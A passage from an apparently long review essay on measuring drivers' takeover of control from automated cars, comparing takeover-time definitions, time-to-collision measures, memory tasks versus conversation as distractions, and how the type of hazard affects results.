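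Changing only the threshold moves her takeover time from 1.4 to 3.5 seconds. It can also change whether the phone call appears to matter. Suppose that without the call she would have taken hold of the wheel at the same moment but decided to brake half a second sooner. The call would then add half a second to her takeover time under the higher threshold and nothing under the lower one. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf found a similar pattern in a 2016 experiment that Louw and colleagues discuss. Secondary tasks did not delay drivers' hands returning to the wheel, but slightly delayed their intervention.

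### From 0.87 to 19.8 seconds

Definitions explain only part of the published range, because the shortest and longest times come from very different situations. The stop-sign mean of 0.87 seconds comes from *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016), where the cue was obvious and called for one response. In the same experiment, drivers often did not react at all when the automation failed at low speed, so they were not quick in general.

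*An evaluation of inclusive dialogue-based interfaces for the takeover of control* (Politis, Langdon and colleagues, 2018) reports the mean of 19.8 seconds with a 60-second countdown. The interfaces it tested were meant to make drivers more aware of the situation before they took over, so a driver who took 20 seconds was using the system as intended. Times also varied widely between drivers, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds, compared with 0.24 seconds for the stop sign.

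Long times like these are a poor measure of how fast a driver could respond if necessary, and short ones are an equally poor guide to routine handovers. According to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton warned against basing the lead time for ordinary handovers on experiments with emergencies. In their study of ordinary motorway driving, takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

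### Taking over and avoiding a crash

A quick first input is useful only if it helps the driver avoid a crash. Louw and colleagues tested this in a moving-base simulator at Leeds with 75 drivers in five groups. While the car drove itself along a motorway, two groups had a clear view of the road, one with no task and the other repeating digits aloud as they heard them. A grey screen partly or wholly hid the road from the other three groups, one of which also answered quiz questions. After 100 seconds the screen cleared and an alert invited drivers to check the road and intervene if necessary. In the two critical events, the car ahead began braking at 5 metres per second squared three seconds later. A driver who did nothing for another three seconds would hit it.

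Drivers with a clear view and no task took over soonest, after an average of 3.70 seconds, and those with a fully hidden view and no quiz took longest, at 4.53 seconds. The difference across the groups was statistically significant, but the groups began evasive action at about the same time, between 4.68 and 5.10 seconds after the alert (p = 0.75). Those with a clear view and no task had control for an average of 1.25 seconds before they responded to the car ahead. They may have taken over because of the alert and only then worked out what the danger was.

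The digit task gave a similar result. Drivers who repeated digits took over at 4.11 seconds, 0.4 seconds later than drivers with no task, but the two groups began evasive action at nearly the same time (4.93 and 4.95 seconds, respectively). The 0.4-second difference may be due to chance, since each group had only 15 drivers and individual times varied by more than a second.

Of the 124 takeovers that the team analysed, 16 ended in a collision. A long takeover time did not predict which ones. A late start to the evasive action did, when the team measured lateness by how fast the gap was closing relative to its size:

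inverse time to collision = closing speed ÷ gap

A driver closing at 10 metres per second on a car 50 metres ahead has a time to collision of five seconds, or an inverse time to collision of 0.2 per second. At 25 metres, the time to collision is two and a half seconds and the inverse is 0.4 per second. The inverse rises with the danger and falls to zero when the gap stops closing, whereas time to collision goes to infinity. The inverse is also roughly the rate at which the image of the car ahead expands relative to its size, a cue drivers can see and researchers call looming.

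The measure distinguishes between responses that take the same time. For example, two drivers might both start braking two seconds after a request. If one is 60 metres from the car ahead and closing at 6 metres per second, the measure is 0.1 per second. If the other is 30 metres away and closing at 12 metres per second, it is 0.4 per second.

In all 16 collisions, the driver began evasive action after inverse time to collision had passed about 0.3 per second. The drivers who crashed had only braked, and some who started just as late avoided a collision by steering. All the collisions happened in the first of the two critical events, so experience seems to have helped.

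The data can't rule out that taking over early helps. Drivers took over before the car ahead braked in 13 of the 108 takeovers without a crash, but in none of the 16 that ended in one. At the rate seen in the takeovers without a crash, 16 takeovers would include no early ones about one time in eight by chance. The team also excluded 26 cases, including 11 skids and one driver who never responded, and some of these probably ended badly. Because everyone faced the same scripted event, inverse time to collision mostly measures how late the driver acted. The experiment is good evidence for timing the evasive action instead of the first touch. Inverse time to collision is more useful for comparing events with different speeds and gaps.

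The braking a driver needs also depends on the closing speed and on whether the vehicle ahead is braking, so 0.3 per second is not a general safety limit either. To stop just short of something stationary, a driver needs steady braking equal to half the closing speed multiplied by the inverse time to collision. The driver in the invented trial began braking 72 metres from the pedestrian, when the inverse time to collision was 20 ÷ 72 = 0.28 per second, and needed only 2.8 metres per second squared. A driver closing at 10 metres per second on a car that is braking at 5 metres per second squared, with an inverse time to collision of 0.3 per second, needs 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 metres per second squared, which is close to an emergency stop.

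### How well the driver took over

In a companion report on designing experiments, ISO (2020) divides takeover performance into response time and the quality of control afterwards. Of the 71 papers Cao and colleagues reviewed, 19 used the standard deviation of lane position and 17 used minimum time to collision. Fewer used maximum acceleration or braking.

Lane-position variability measures how much the car wanders from side to side. It suits events in which the driver has to stay in lane, but a deliberate lane change around a wreck also raises it. For such an event, measurement should start only after the car has settled in its new lane.

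High peak deceleration can indicate panic or a sensible response to a hazard noticed late. The 2026 hearing-loss study uses the largest combined braking and sideways acceleration and counts lower values as smoother takeovers, so a driver who brakes too gently to avoid a pedestrian scores well. Louw and colleagues instead examined whether drivers moved the pedal or wheel faster in more critical situations. Drivers generally did, regardless of how much of the road they had been able to see, so harsh braking may mainly indicate that the driver started responding late.

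Minimum time to collision measures how close the takeover came to a crash, but time to collision can keep falling even while the driver is braking hard enough to avoid one. Wang and Zhou show that it falls until the driver's braking, relative to the vehicle ahead, exceeds the closing speed squared divided by the gap, which is twice the steady braking needed to avoid a crash. In the invented trial, the driver brakes hard enough from the start, yet her time to collision falls from 3.6 seconds to 1.9 before it recovers. Peng and colleagues, who set their high-risk limit at 1.5 seconds, would class this as low risk, but Wang and Zhou would class it as a low safety margin because it is below 2.5 seconds.

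With that caution, the recent road data support the older simulator result that the danger continues after the driver's first input. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of them, time to collision reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. The conflict took a median of about 2.1 seconds to resolve.

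### Which measure for which decision

An engineer choosing between two warning sounds can time the driver's first glance at the road or the moment the hands reach the wheel, since a warning sound is meant first to get the driver's attention. Those measures don't test well whether conversation slows drivers down, because much of the likely delay comes later, in understanding the scene and choosing a response. A study of conversation should mainly measure the time from the takeover request to the start of evasive action. Reporting the first glance and first input as well would show where any delay arose. If drivers could see the hazard before the request, timing should start when the hazard began to threaten.

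Inverse time to collision at the start of evasive action is more informative than response time in seconds alone for comparing how drivers respond to a pedestrian and to a crash scene, because it accounts for differences in speed and distance. Execution durations can be compared fairly only if drivers avoid both hazards in the same way.

How early the car must warn its driver depends on the time until evasive action begins, plus the time and distance the manoeuvre takes. In the invented trial, proper braking began after 3.4 seconds, but the driver needed another 6.7 seconds to stop. For deciding how long emergency braking support should stay ready after a takeover, the relevant measure is how time to collision changes until the gap stops closing.

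Experimenters can keep most of these options open by recording the hazard's position and the full pedal and steering signals, which Louw and colleagues sampled 60 times a second. Readers usually have only the paper, so they can't compare its figure with others unless it gives the start, the stop and the threshold.

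## Distracting the driver without taking the eyes off the road

The 2-back task and conversation both occupy the driver's mind but leave the eyes and hands free. They differ in how heavy the mental load is, how precisely an experimenter can measure it, and whether the driver can break off the activity when the road looks dangerous.

### A memory task or a conversation

The 2-back task lets the experimenter control how demanding the distraction is. In the standard procedure, a voice reads out ten random digits 2.25 seconds apart, and the driver repeats aloud the digit from two places earlier. To make the task easier, the experimenter can use the same kind of list but ask for the previous digit (1-back) or the one just heard (0-back). Each answer is right or wrong, so the task can be scored, and another laboratory can repeat it exactly.

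Experimenters can't set the difficulty of a conversation or mark the answers right or wrong. Even with scripted questions, a talkative driver and a terse one have different conversations. The topic matters too. *Exploring the benefits of conversing with a digital voice assistant* (Mahajan, Large and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2017 experiment in which Saxby, Matthews and Neubauer phoned drivers of an automated car for 30 seconds at a time and asked about their experience of a traffic collision. The calls distressed the drivers, who then drove worse after taking over, perhaps as much because of the distress as the talking.

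The effect of a conversation also depends on who the driver is talking to. A passenger can see the road and stop talking when a lorry pulls out, while a caller carries on. In a 2008 study that Mahajan and colleagues cite, passengers who talked with the driver about the surrounding traffic offset some of the distraction. A paper that reports only "conversation" therefore omits details readers need, namely the topic, whether the other speaker could see the road, and whether that speaker stopped at the takeover request.

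The 2-back task is unrealistic, since nobody does it in a car. Hwang, Choi and Kim, in *Effects of in-vehicle auditory interactions on takeover performance*, asked 25 people to try six spoken tasks for two minutes each, without driving, and rate the demand on the NASA Task Load Index. The 2-back task averaged 57 out of 100 and the 1-back 35. Answering a voice assistant's everyday questions, such as what they had eaten last night, averaged 29, and listening to an audiobook 11. An ordinary chat is therefore probably closer in demand to a 1-back task than to a 2-back. Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) used the 2-back task in *The impact of N-back-induced mental workload and time budget on takeover performance*, but they also doubt that memory tasks are equivalent to phone calls.

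A driver can pause a conversation but not a 2-back task. The 2-back task is therefore better for testing the effect of a heavy load, provided the driver keeps doing the task until the request sounds. Conversation is better for testing what happens when drivers manage the load as they would on a real trip. Studies that use conversation should record whether the driver was listening, thinking or speaking when the request came.

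### What multiple resource theory predicts

Under multiple resource theory, a spoken task can be expected to do little harm, because it uses hearing and speech while watching the road uses sight. However, as Hwang and colleagues explain, the theory also includes a limit on a person's total capacity. Both tasks require thought, and if their combined demand exceeds that limit, performance on at least one must fall.

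Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver has 100 units of capacity and watching the road takes 50. If a spoken task needs 30, she has enough capacity for both, but if it needs 70, she is 20 units short. She can take those 20 units from watching the road, from the spoken task, or from both. The theory does not predict which she will choose, only that easy spoken tasks should be harmless and hard ones may not be.

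Researchers need to measure both takeover times and 2-back scores to determine how a driver handled the road and the digit task together. If takeover times hold steady while scores drop, she prioritized the road. If both hold steady, she had enough capacity for both. If scores hold steady while takeovers get slower, she prioritized the digits.

This reasoning applies to two tasks done at once, as at Level 2, whereas a Level 3 driver has to switch from one task to another. *Overall effects of non-driving related activities' characteristics on takeover performance*, a meta-analysis of Level 3 studies, found longer takeover times after activities that required mental processing unlike that of driving. This is nearly the opposite of the prediction for simultaneous tasks, which should interfere more the more similar they are. Working out a route mentally might therefore be a bad task for a driver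 who has to monitor the road but a fairly good one for a driver who doesn't. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but the possibility is a reason not to apply results from one level to the other.

### Checking that the task loaded the driver

A manipulation check should establish that the distracting task was demanding and that the driver was actually doing it. Ratings show whether the task was demanding. Scores help show whether the driver was doing it if the experimenter has also scored each driver on the task alone, because a low score while driving can mean either that the task was hard or that the driver had given up on it.

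Goodridge and colleagues had drivers rate mental demand after each of two long drives. The average rating was 39 out of 100 without the 2-back task and 79 with it. Both drives contained the same kinds of takeover, so the difference reflects the task. Drivers' gaze also narrowed during the task, which is hard to explain if they were ignoring it. In the Villanova experiment, however, ratings collected after each takeover were lower with the 2-back task.

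*Evaluating Effects of Cognitive Load, Takeover Request Lead Time, and Traffic Density* (Du, Kim and colleagues, 2020) relied on drivers' task scores to compare cognitive load. Drivers got about 95 per cent of the answers right in a 1-back task and 89 per cent in a 2-back task, where they also answered about 0.04 seconds more slowly. This shows that the 2-back task was harder, but not how much either task loaded drivers compared with no task, because every driver always had one.

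Hwang and colleagues collected their pre-test ratings from people who were not driving and were 23 on average, while the drivers in their main experiment averaged 44. The ratings are useful for choosing tasks but can't establish what the drivers experienced. The drivers' own scores were more informative. Their accuracy on the 2-back task was 10 percentage points lower in the automated car than in practice. On the 1-back task it was about 4 points lower, which could be chance.

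When a check fails, as it did at Villanova, an unchanged takeover time is not evidence about mental load. The experiment can still show what happened when drivers were told to talk or recall digits. That may be all a carmaker needs to know about conversation, but it is of little use for the 2-back task, which researchers use only to create mental load. It is safest to run the check in a pilot with the full simulator set-up, while researchers can still change the task.

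### Braking behind a slowing car

The Leeds experiment is the most informative test so far of a purely mental task at Level 2. Goodridge and colleagues analysed data from 37 drivers aged 22 to 65 in a moving-base simulator. Each made two drives of about 35 minutes on a three-lane motorway. During the automated stretches, they did the 2-back task on one drive and only watched the road on the other.

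Each drive contained ten events. In each event, drivers drove by hand at 70 mph for 30 seconds, then the automation engaged and they took their hands and feet off the controls. About two minutes later, a tone sounded and a steering-wheel icon flashed red. In four of the ten events, the car ahead began to brake at that moment. In the other six, either there was no car ahead or the car ahead kept its speed, so drivers could not assume that the tone meant danger.

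The car ahead was always 25 metres away and travelling at the same speed. If it brakes at a rate *a* and the driver does nothing, the gap closes after a time *t* given by:

25 = ½ × *a* × *t*²

If the car ahead brakes at 5.55 metres per second squared, the driver has three seconds before a collision. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the driver has five. The paper calls these times to collision, but strictly they are time budgets, because two cars at the same speed are not on course to collide until the one in front brakes.

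The authors estimated the effects with a Bayesian model, which gives a range that contains the true value with 95 per cent probability if the model is right. These are the estimates for the speed and quality of the takeover:

| Measure | 3 s budget, no task | 5 s budget, no task | Effect of the longer budget | Effect of 2-back with a 3 s budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to brake (s) | 1.16 | 1.28 | +0.13 (0.02 to 0.24) | −0.01 (−0.11 to 0.10) |
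| Time to hands on wheel (s) | 1.29 | 1.43 | +0.14 (−0.02 to 0.30) | −0.03 (−0.17 to 0.13) |
| Average braking afterwards (m/s²) | 3.22 | 1.70 | −1.52 (−1.88 to −1.14) | −0.25 (−0.77 to 0.28) |
| Lane-position variability (m) | 0.36 | 0.25 | −0.11 (−0.20 to −0.02) | −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.11) |

The paper reports the 2-back effects on times and lane position on a logarithmic scale. The last column shows them in ordinary units, with the model's other estimates held at their central values. For braking, the model divides the 1.156 seconds into a fixed minimum of 0.457 seconds and a variable part of 0.699 seconds. The 2-back coefficient of −0.018 multiplies the variable part by 0.98, shortening it by about a hundredth of a second. Converting the ends of the coefficient's interval, −0.167 and 0.132, in the same way gives the range in the table.

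Drivers rated mental demand twice as high with the 2-back memory task as without it, but they braked and took hold of the wheel at almost the same time. The interval for braking rules out an average delay of much more than a tenth of a second in this event. The estimates for lane position are less precise, and the task could have made drivers wander almost 30 per cent more or 30 per cent less. There was no clear evidence that the task slowed responses more when the time budget was shorter.

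Only the steering showed a reliable effect of the task. With three seconds available, average sideways acceleration over the next half-minute was 0.26 metres per second squared without a task and 0.21 after the 2-back task. With five seconds, the pattern reversed, to 0.21 without a task and 0.26 after it. The researchers suggest that in the tighter event undistracted drivers tried to steer round the car ahead while distracted drivers settled for braking, and that with more time distracted drivers decided late and then had to steer harder. This is possible, but the explanation came after the result. The differences are also tiny, and this was one finding among several outcomes, so it needs to be replicated.

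The analysis also excluded collisions and takeovers where drivers already had their hands on the wheel or responded implausibly fast. Thirty-seven drivers with eight critical events each should give 296 takeovers, but the models used 241. The paper doesn't report how many of the missing 55 were collisions or came from the 2-back drive. If distraction made a few drivers respond far too late, the exclusions would have removed the evidence of this.

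Mental load may also affect drivers' responses less in rear-end events than in others. The authors attribute this to drivers braking almost automatically when the car ahead suddenly looks larger. Drivers also did not have to detect the danger themselves, because the tone signalled them to act.

### Spoken tasks with no warning

Hwang and colleagues gave drivers no takeover request. They submitted their paper in November 2023, before the Leeds publication. Fifty drivers, ten each in their twenties, thirties, forties, fifties and sixties, sat in a simulated Level 2 car at 50 km/h. After one to two minutes, the car ahead stopped suddenly or a pedestrian stepped out from the left or right pavement. A driver who did nothing would hit the car or pedestrian about two seconds later. Each driver went through this once without a task and once with each spoken task.

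| Task | Rated demand (0–100) | Mean reaction time (s) | Change from no task (s), with 95% interval | Successful takeovers (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.88 | – | 43 |
| 0-back | 11 | 0.88 | +0.02 (−0.04 to 0.07) | 41 |
| Audiobook | 11 | 0.91 | +0.04 (−0.01 to 0.10) | 38 |
| Replying to messages by voice | 29 | 1.02 | +0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 34 |
| 1-back | 35 | 0.96 | +0.08 (0.02 to 0.14) | 34 |
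| 2-back | 57 | 0.98 | +0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 36 |

The changes were estimated with a model that accounts for differences between drivers and types of hazard, so they differ slightly from the gaps between the averages. The table omits a number-guessing game, which the researchers excluded from this analysis because its rated demand fell between their easy and moderate groups.

The results partly fit the theory. Easy spoken tasks made no clear difference, while harder ones delayed drivers by about a tenth of a second. But the 2-back task was rated twice as demanding as spoken messaging and caused no more delay. In later interviews, 13 of 17 drivers said they had deliberately paid less attention to the 2-back task and more to the road, which is consistent with their lower scores.

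The paper also emphasizes that takeover success was significantly lower with the 1-back task and with messaging, but not with the 2-back task. The counts differ by only two drivers (34 and 36 successes), which is no evidence that the 2-back task was safer. A further analysis linked poorer 2-back scores to more frequent use of steering and brakes together, but its odds ratios run to 27 digits, which usually means that a model has too little data to give usable estimates. The drop in 2-back scores is better evidence that drivers set the task aside.

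In this event a tenth of a second mattered, because a two-second budget leaves so little time to spare that a small delay can turn a near miss into a collision. If the car ahead stops instantly 27 metres away, a driver at 50 km/h who brakes after 0.88 seconds has 14.8 metres left and needs to brake at 6.5 metres per second squared. If she brakes after 0.99 seconds, she has 13.2 metres left and needs 7.3 metres per second squared, which is close to the limit of many cars even on a dry road.

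### Harder memory tasks, arithmetic and directions

Du and colleagues tested 80 university students in a simulated Level 3 car in 2020. Drivers watched pictures on a mounted tablet and pressed a button to say whether the current picture matched the one shown one step earlier or, in another version of the task, two steps earlier. The task used their eyes and hands as well as their memory, but the visual and manual demands were the same in both versions, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of memory load.

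Drivers took 2.24 seconds on average to take over when doing the 1-back task and 2.30 seconds when doing the 2-back task, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.51). They looked up later with the 2-back task, after 1.26 seconds rather than 1.01. Nearly all of that delay occurred in heavy oncoming traffic. The paper's proposed explanation is that drivers with the easier task had already been glancing up at the traffic. The quarter-second delay in looking up had disappeared by the first steering or pedal input, perhaps because drivers were still moving their hands to the wheel, as in the two-track model of Zeeb and colleagues. The threshold for a pedal input was also only 1 per cent, so some of these inputs may have come before the driver had decided what to do.

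*Effects of cognitive and visual loads on driving performance after take-over request* (Choi, Sato and colleagues, 2020) compared drivers who had no task with drivers who had an easy or difficult one. According to Goodridge and colleagues, the difficulty of the memory task had no consistent effect on response time when drivers had to avoid another vehicle. But each step up in load added about 0.3 seconds between the start of steering and the moment the car crossed into the next lane. Timing only the first input would leave out this delay. Goodridge and colleagues also cite a 2025 Level 2 experiment by Sun and He, in which mental load made drivers prepare later for hazards they could have anticipated.

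The kind of thinking may also matter. In Wang and colleagues' 2025 arithmetic task, drivers counted backwards from 3,000 in threes or fives. In the spatial task, they listened to a route description and worked out which way the traveller was facing. As rated load increased, takeover time rose more steeply for counting than for the memory task, by 0.07 seconds (0.02 to 0.12).

The authors interpret this as a fixed delay of 0.07 seconds at any given load. But the figure appears to be a difference between two slopes. If so, it applies to each point on their 21-point load scale, and ten points of extra load would separate the tasks by 0.7 seconds. That would be a large effect, but it relies on load ratings that drivers gave after the takeovers. The authors also don't report an average time for each difficulty level, so the experiment can't cleanly estimate the effect of a harder task. Its finding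 about arithmetic is still consistent with the Level 3 meta-analysis, since counting backwards has little in common with driving.

### Hands, eyes and mind across many studies

Zhang and colleagues pooled studies to estimate how much different tasks and circumstances change takeover time. They averaged the differences that individual experiments had found between pairs of conditions, and they also fitted one model to all 520 average takeover times from the 129 studies, published between 2000 and 2018. The model's figures in this table are changes from 2.15 seconds, the time a typical urgent Level 3 takeover takes.

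| Comparison | Average difference within studies (s) | Difference in the model (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Handheld device | +1.33 | +0.56 |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 | +0.20 |
| Less urgent event or longer time budget | +1.35 | +1.28 |
| Other road users to consider | +0.49 | +0.43 |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 | not estimated |

The two figures for handheld devices differ partly because the model estimates the effect as a percentage. Holding a device adds 26 per cent to the time, which amounts to more seconds when the driver is in less of a hurry and so takes longer anyway. Each within-study average is also based on only 4 to 17 comparisons.

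Neither spoken tasks nor tasks that load working memory had a significant effect on takeover time. In the raw data, takeover time averaged 2.60 seconds with a task that loaded working memory and 2.78 seconds without one. The group without one included people who were holding phones or reading, so the difference doesn't show that memory tasks speed drivers up. Zhang and colleagues removed the non-significant factors from their model, so they give no interval for mental load, and readers can't tell how large an effect the data would rule out.

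A later meta-analysis of 42 papers, *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), found that drivers took longer to take over after tasks that combined looking and thinking, and longer still after tasks that also occupied the hands. This agrees with the 2019 ranking, but because these tasks involved both looking and thinking, the result still doesn't isolate the effect of thinking.

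Experience also matters when interpreting the memory-task experiments. Drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. The Leeds drivers each had 20 takeovers after practice, and Wang's had 21. The Leeds team found no effect of event order, but its drivers still knew that a request was coming every few minutes. Someone who has to take back control for the first time in months, in the middle of a phone call, would not be expecting it.

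### When talking helps

The evidence on conversation is mixed. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, a phone conversation in light traffic added about 0.2 seconds to takeover time. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which mental tasks such as talking with passengers were associated with poorer control of speed and steering. They also cite a 2024 simulator study of takeovers after four activities, in which drivers who had been conversing performed best, ahead of those who had been monitoring.

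Differences in how long the car had been driving itself may explain much of this disagreement. Long monitoring can cause passive fatigue, a loss of alertness from having too little to do. Mahajan and colleagues conclude from the studies they review that 20 minutes of automated driving is enough to cause a significant decline in alertness. In one 2018 study, drivers were as tired after 20 minutes of automated driving as after 40 to 50 minutes of manual driving. In the Leeds, Villanova, Hwang and Du experiments, the car drove itself for about two minutes at most before each takeover. Such experiments can detect harm from talking, but they are unlikely to detect a benefit, because drivers have little time to become fatigued.

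Studies of fatigue use longer drives. Mahajan and colleagues had 24 drivers each make one automated drive with a voice assistant and one without, and take over near the end. The assistant talked intermittently about the traffic and surroundings. With it, drivers were more alert and looked more often at traffic signals, roadside objects and the road. The researchers report that it made a timely takeover 39 per cent more likely. That figure comes from a model of how long drivers took to respond, so it does not mean that 39 per cent more of them succeeded.

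The assistant also told drivers about the traffic ahead, which gave them an advantage that a chat about dinner would not. The paper also argues that the assistant should not talk about traffic at the point of takeover, because that could distract the driver. The result therefore supports conversation before a takeover but provides little evidence about drivers who are mid-sentence when the request sounds.

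*Driven to Discussion* (Large, Burnett and colleagues, 2018) is an earlier study of a similar assistant in manual driving. It had 20 people complete two 30-minute simulator drives in the early afternoon, when people tend to be sleepy. A hidden researcher operated the assistant. According to Mahajan and colleagues, short, intermittent conversations kept these drivers more alert. They also cite a 2013 study suggesting that occasional talk is better than continuous talk, which can itself become a distraction.

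*Small Talk, Big Impact?* (Cockram, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in a real car. Forty people with an average age of 57 rode in a Level 3 prototype on a closed track in Australia. They watched videos for about 35 minutes, then sat through repeated three-minute laps with nothing to do. Near the end, a language-model assistant started a two-minute conversation with 25 of them, asking what they could see and whether they had noticed any wildlife. It was instructed to pause if the driver seemed busy and to stop if it became a distraction.

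Drivers found the assistant helpful for staying alert. The team also issued a takeover request on the final lap, but did not analyse how well drivers responded. So the study supports the claim that drivers like such an assistant and feel more awake with it, but does not show that they take over sooner.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because a conversation can take up mental capacity at the moment of the request and still leave the driver better able to take over than half an hour of silence would. To separate the effects, an experiment could cross short and long automated stretches with three conditions: no conversation, conversation that ends a minute before the request, and conversation that continues through it. If talking mainly prevents fatigue, the drivers who stopped a minute early should do best after the long stretch but no better than the silent drivers after the short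 one.

### How large the delay can be

For urgent braking at Level 2, the data are consistent with only a small average delay from a purely mental task. The delay was essentially zero in the Leeds data, with an interval reaching up to 0.10 seconds. Hwang and colleagues found a delay of 0.11 seconds for the 2-back task, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.17. A true delay of between 0.05 and 0.10 seconds would fit both results, even if one is called "no effect" and the other "a significant effect". Körber's results for a phone conversation suggest that the delay could be nearer 0.2 seconds in some Level 3 events.

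A delay of a tenth of a second is between a third and a half of what Zhang and colleagues found for visual tasks, and less than a fifth of their lower estimate for handheld devices. At 70 mph, a car travels about three metres in that time, compared with 18 to 42 metres during the delay from a handheld device.

The limit is much less certain when the driver has to decide what to do. In such takeovers, Choi and colleagues found extra time between the start of steering and the lane change, and Wang and colleagues found that takeover times rose with rated load. The delay could be several tenths of a second. An average can also hide a few drivers who respond very late, especially when the analysis excludes collisions. Planning for a delay of about 0.2 seconds would therefore be reasonable when a talking driver only has to brake, but nobody has measured the delay well enough to set a figure for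 a driver who must also choose between braking and changing lanes.

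## Choosing the event that triggers the takeover

Talking delays a driver's response by about a tenth of a second when she only has to brake, but it may delay her more when she also has to decide what to do. The hazard that the experimenter puts in the road largely determines which of these delays a study measures. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, reviewed 36 simulator studies and found an obstructed or narrowing lane in 20 of them, a slow or braking car ahead in seven, and a pedestrian, dog or cyclist in only three. Published takeover times are therefore a poor guide to how drivers respond to pedestrians.

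### What "event type" consists of

A pedestrian and a crash scene differ in at least six ways, and an experimenter can change most of them one at a time. This table describes a typical version of each event:

| Property | Pedestrian stepping out | Stationary crash scene | Car ahead braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time budget | Often short | Short or long, depending on when the request sounds | Depends on the gap and how hard the car brakes |
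| Movement | Across the lane | None | Along the lane |
| Predictability | Low: may stop, run or turn back | High | Medium: may brake harder or speed up again |
| Visibility before the request | From none to several seconds | Usually long, unless a bend or vehicle hides it | Continuous, but the car looks harmless until it brakes |
| Possible responses | Brake, or steer around | Brake, change lane or drive past | Mostly brake |
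| Harm at stake | Severe, to the pedestrian | Mainly to people in vehicles | Mainly to people in vehicles |

These properties are only defaults for each type of event. A pedestrian can wait at the kerb in plain view and step out 140 metres ahead of the car, or run out from behind a van 30 metres ahead. A wreck just past a bend can be as sudden as either. The harm an event threatens is the hardest property to change without changing the others.

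There is some evidence on how single properties of the event affect takeover. Soares and colleagues describe an experiment by DeGuzman and colleagues in which some drivers met a known limit of the automation and others met an unforeseeable malfunction. Drivers who met the known limit looked at the road more beforehand and took over sooner, which suggests that predictability matters. The event also changes the driver's first input. In the 2022 experiment by Peng and colleagues, most drivers took over by pressing the accelerator when the car ahead kept its speed, whereas most braked in the critical events. Takeover times from the non-critical events measure how soon drivers resumed ordinary driving and are of little use for judging how they would avoid a hazard.

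### Urgency

Drivers respond faster when they have less time. In *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles*, Gold, Happee and Bengler (2017) fitted models to 753 simulator takeovers and checked them against 729 more. Time budget, traffic density and practice strongly influenced how drivers took over, while the secondary task had little influence.

*Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, 2019) reports that takeover time in that work rose by 0.33 seconds for each extra second of time budget, for budgets between 5 and 7.8 seconds. A line through the average takeover times of the studies reviewed in the paper has a slope of 0.27, for budgets from 3 to 30 seconds. The slope is similar for emergencies in manual driving, between 0.2 and 0.3.

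The Leeds experiment implies a much smaller one. Goodridge and colleagues found that drivers braked 0.127 seconds later with a five-second budget than with a three-second budget:

0.127 ÷ (5 − 3) ≈ 0.06 seconds per extra second of budget

Dividing the ends of their interval in the same way gives a range of 0.01 to 0.12, well below both of the older slopes.

Goodridge and colleagues suggest that the older slopes are steeper because they include higher levels of automation, where drivers need not watch the road. A driver who looks up from a film has more to work out than one who was already watching the road, and can use any extra time to do so. The 2022 data from Peng and colleagues fit this explanation. Their drivers were watching videos when the car ahead began to brake at 2 or 4 metres per second squared. After switching off the automation, they took an average of 3.65 seconds to steer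 or press a pedal with the gentler braking and 2.73 seconds with the harder. Based on the study's speeds and gaps, the gentler braking gave drivers about 2.3 seconds more before a collision, so the slope is roughly 0.4. The shallow Leeds slope therefore does not hold for every event in which the car ahead brakes.

But Peng's budgets were also longer, at roughly 5 to 9 seconds, and budget length may itself matter. Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*, note that the effect may vanish when the budget is short, perhaps because drivers respond by reflex. Nobody can brake in much less than half a second, so takeover time must level off as budgets shorten, and a straight line fitted to budgets of up to 30 seconds would hide that.

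The line from McDonald and colleagues also compares different experiments, whereas at Leeds the same people drove both events. Studies with long time budgets tend to involve routine handovers, in which drivers feel no pressure to hurry, so some of the line's slope may reflect differences other than the time budget.

Anyone comparing two hazards needs to know their time budgets, because two extra seconds in the budget could lengthen the takeover time by 0.1 to 0.8 seconds. The upper figure is several times the delay that a phone call caused in Körber's 2016 experiment.

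### Looming

As an object approaches, its image grows in the driver's view. For a small image, the speed of this looming is roughly:

growth of the image ≈ width of the object × closing speed ÷ gap²

Looming, the rate at which the vehicle ahead grows in the driver's view, is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so it is low at first and rises steeply as the gap closes. A car 1.8 metres wide, 50 metres ahead and closing at 10 metres per second, fills about 2 degrees of the view and grows by 0.4 degrees per second. At 25 metres and the same closing speed, it grows by 1.6 degrees per second.

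Strong looming, the rapid growth of an object in the driver's view, can trigger braking with little deliberation. *Simulating the effect of cognitive load on braking responses* (Engström, Markkula and colleagues, 2018) cites experiments in which looming objects captured people's attention and made human and monkey infants try to avoid them. Drivers also get a lot of practice responding to looming, because it nearly always requires them to brake.

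However, looming is only useful close to the hazard. Seven seconds before reaching a wreck at 20 metres per second, a driver is 140 metres away, and the wreck's image grows by about 0.1 degrees per second. With two seconds left, it grows twelve times as fast. The same wreck can therefore trigger a near-reflex or call for a considered decision, depending on when the takeover request sounds. When a pedestrian crosses the lane, the image grows only because the car is approaching, and the driver has to judge from the sideways movement whether the person will be in the way.

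Goodridge and colleagues' own averages cast doubt on their use of looming to explain why the 2-back task did not slow braking at Leeds. In the three-second event, drivers braked after 1.16 seconds, when the inverse time to collision had reached about 0.30 per second. If the same degree of looming had triggered braking in the five-second event, drivers would have braked after about 2.7 seconds. They braked after 1.28 seconds, when the inverse time to collision was 0.11 per second.

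The request tone probably prompted much of the braking. It sounded at the same moment in both events, which would also help explain the shallow slope. Pressing a pedal was one way to switch off the automation, so some drivers may have braked simply to take over.

### Which decisions mental load should harm

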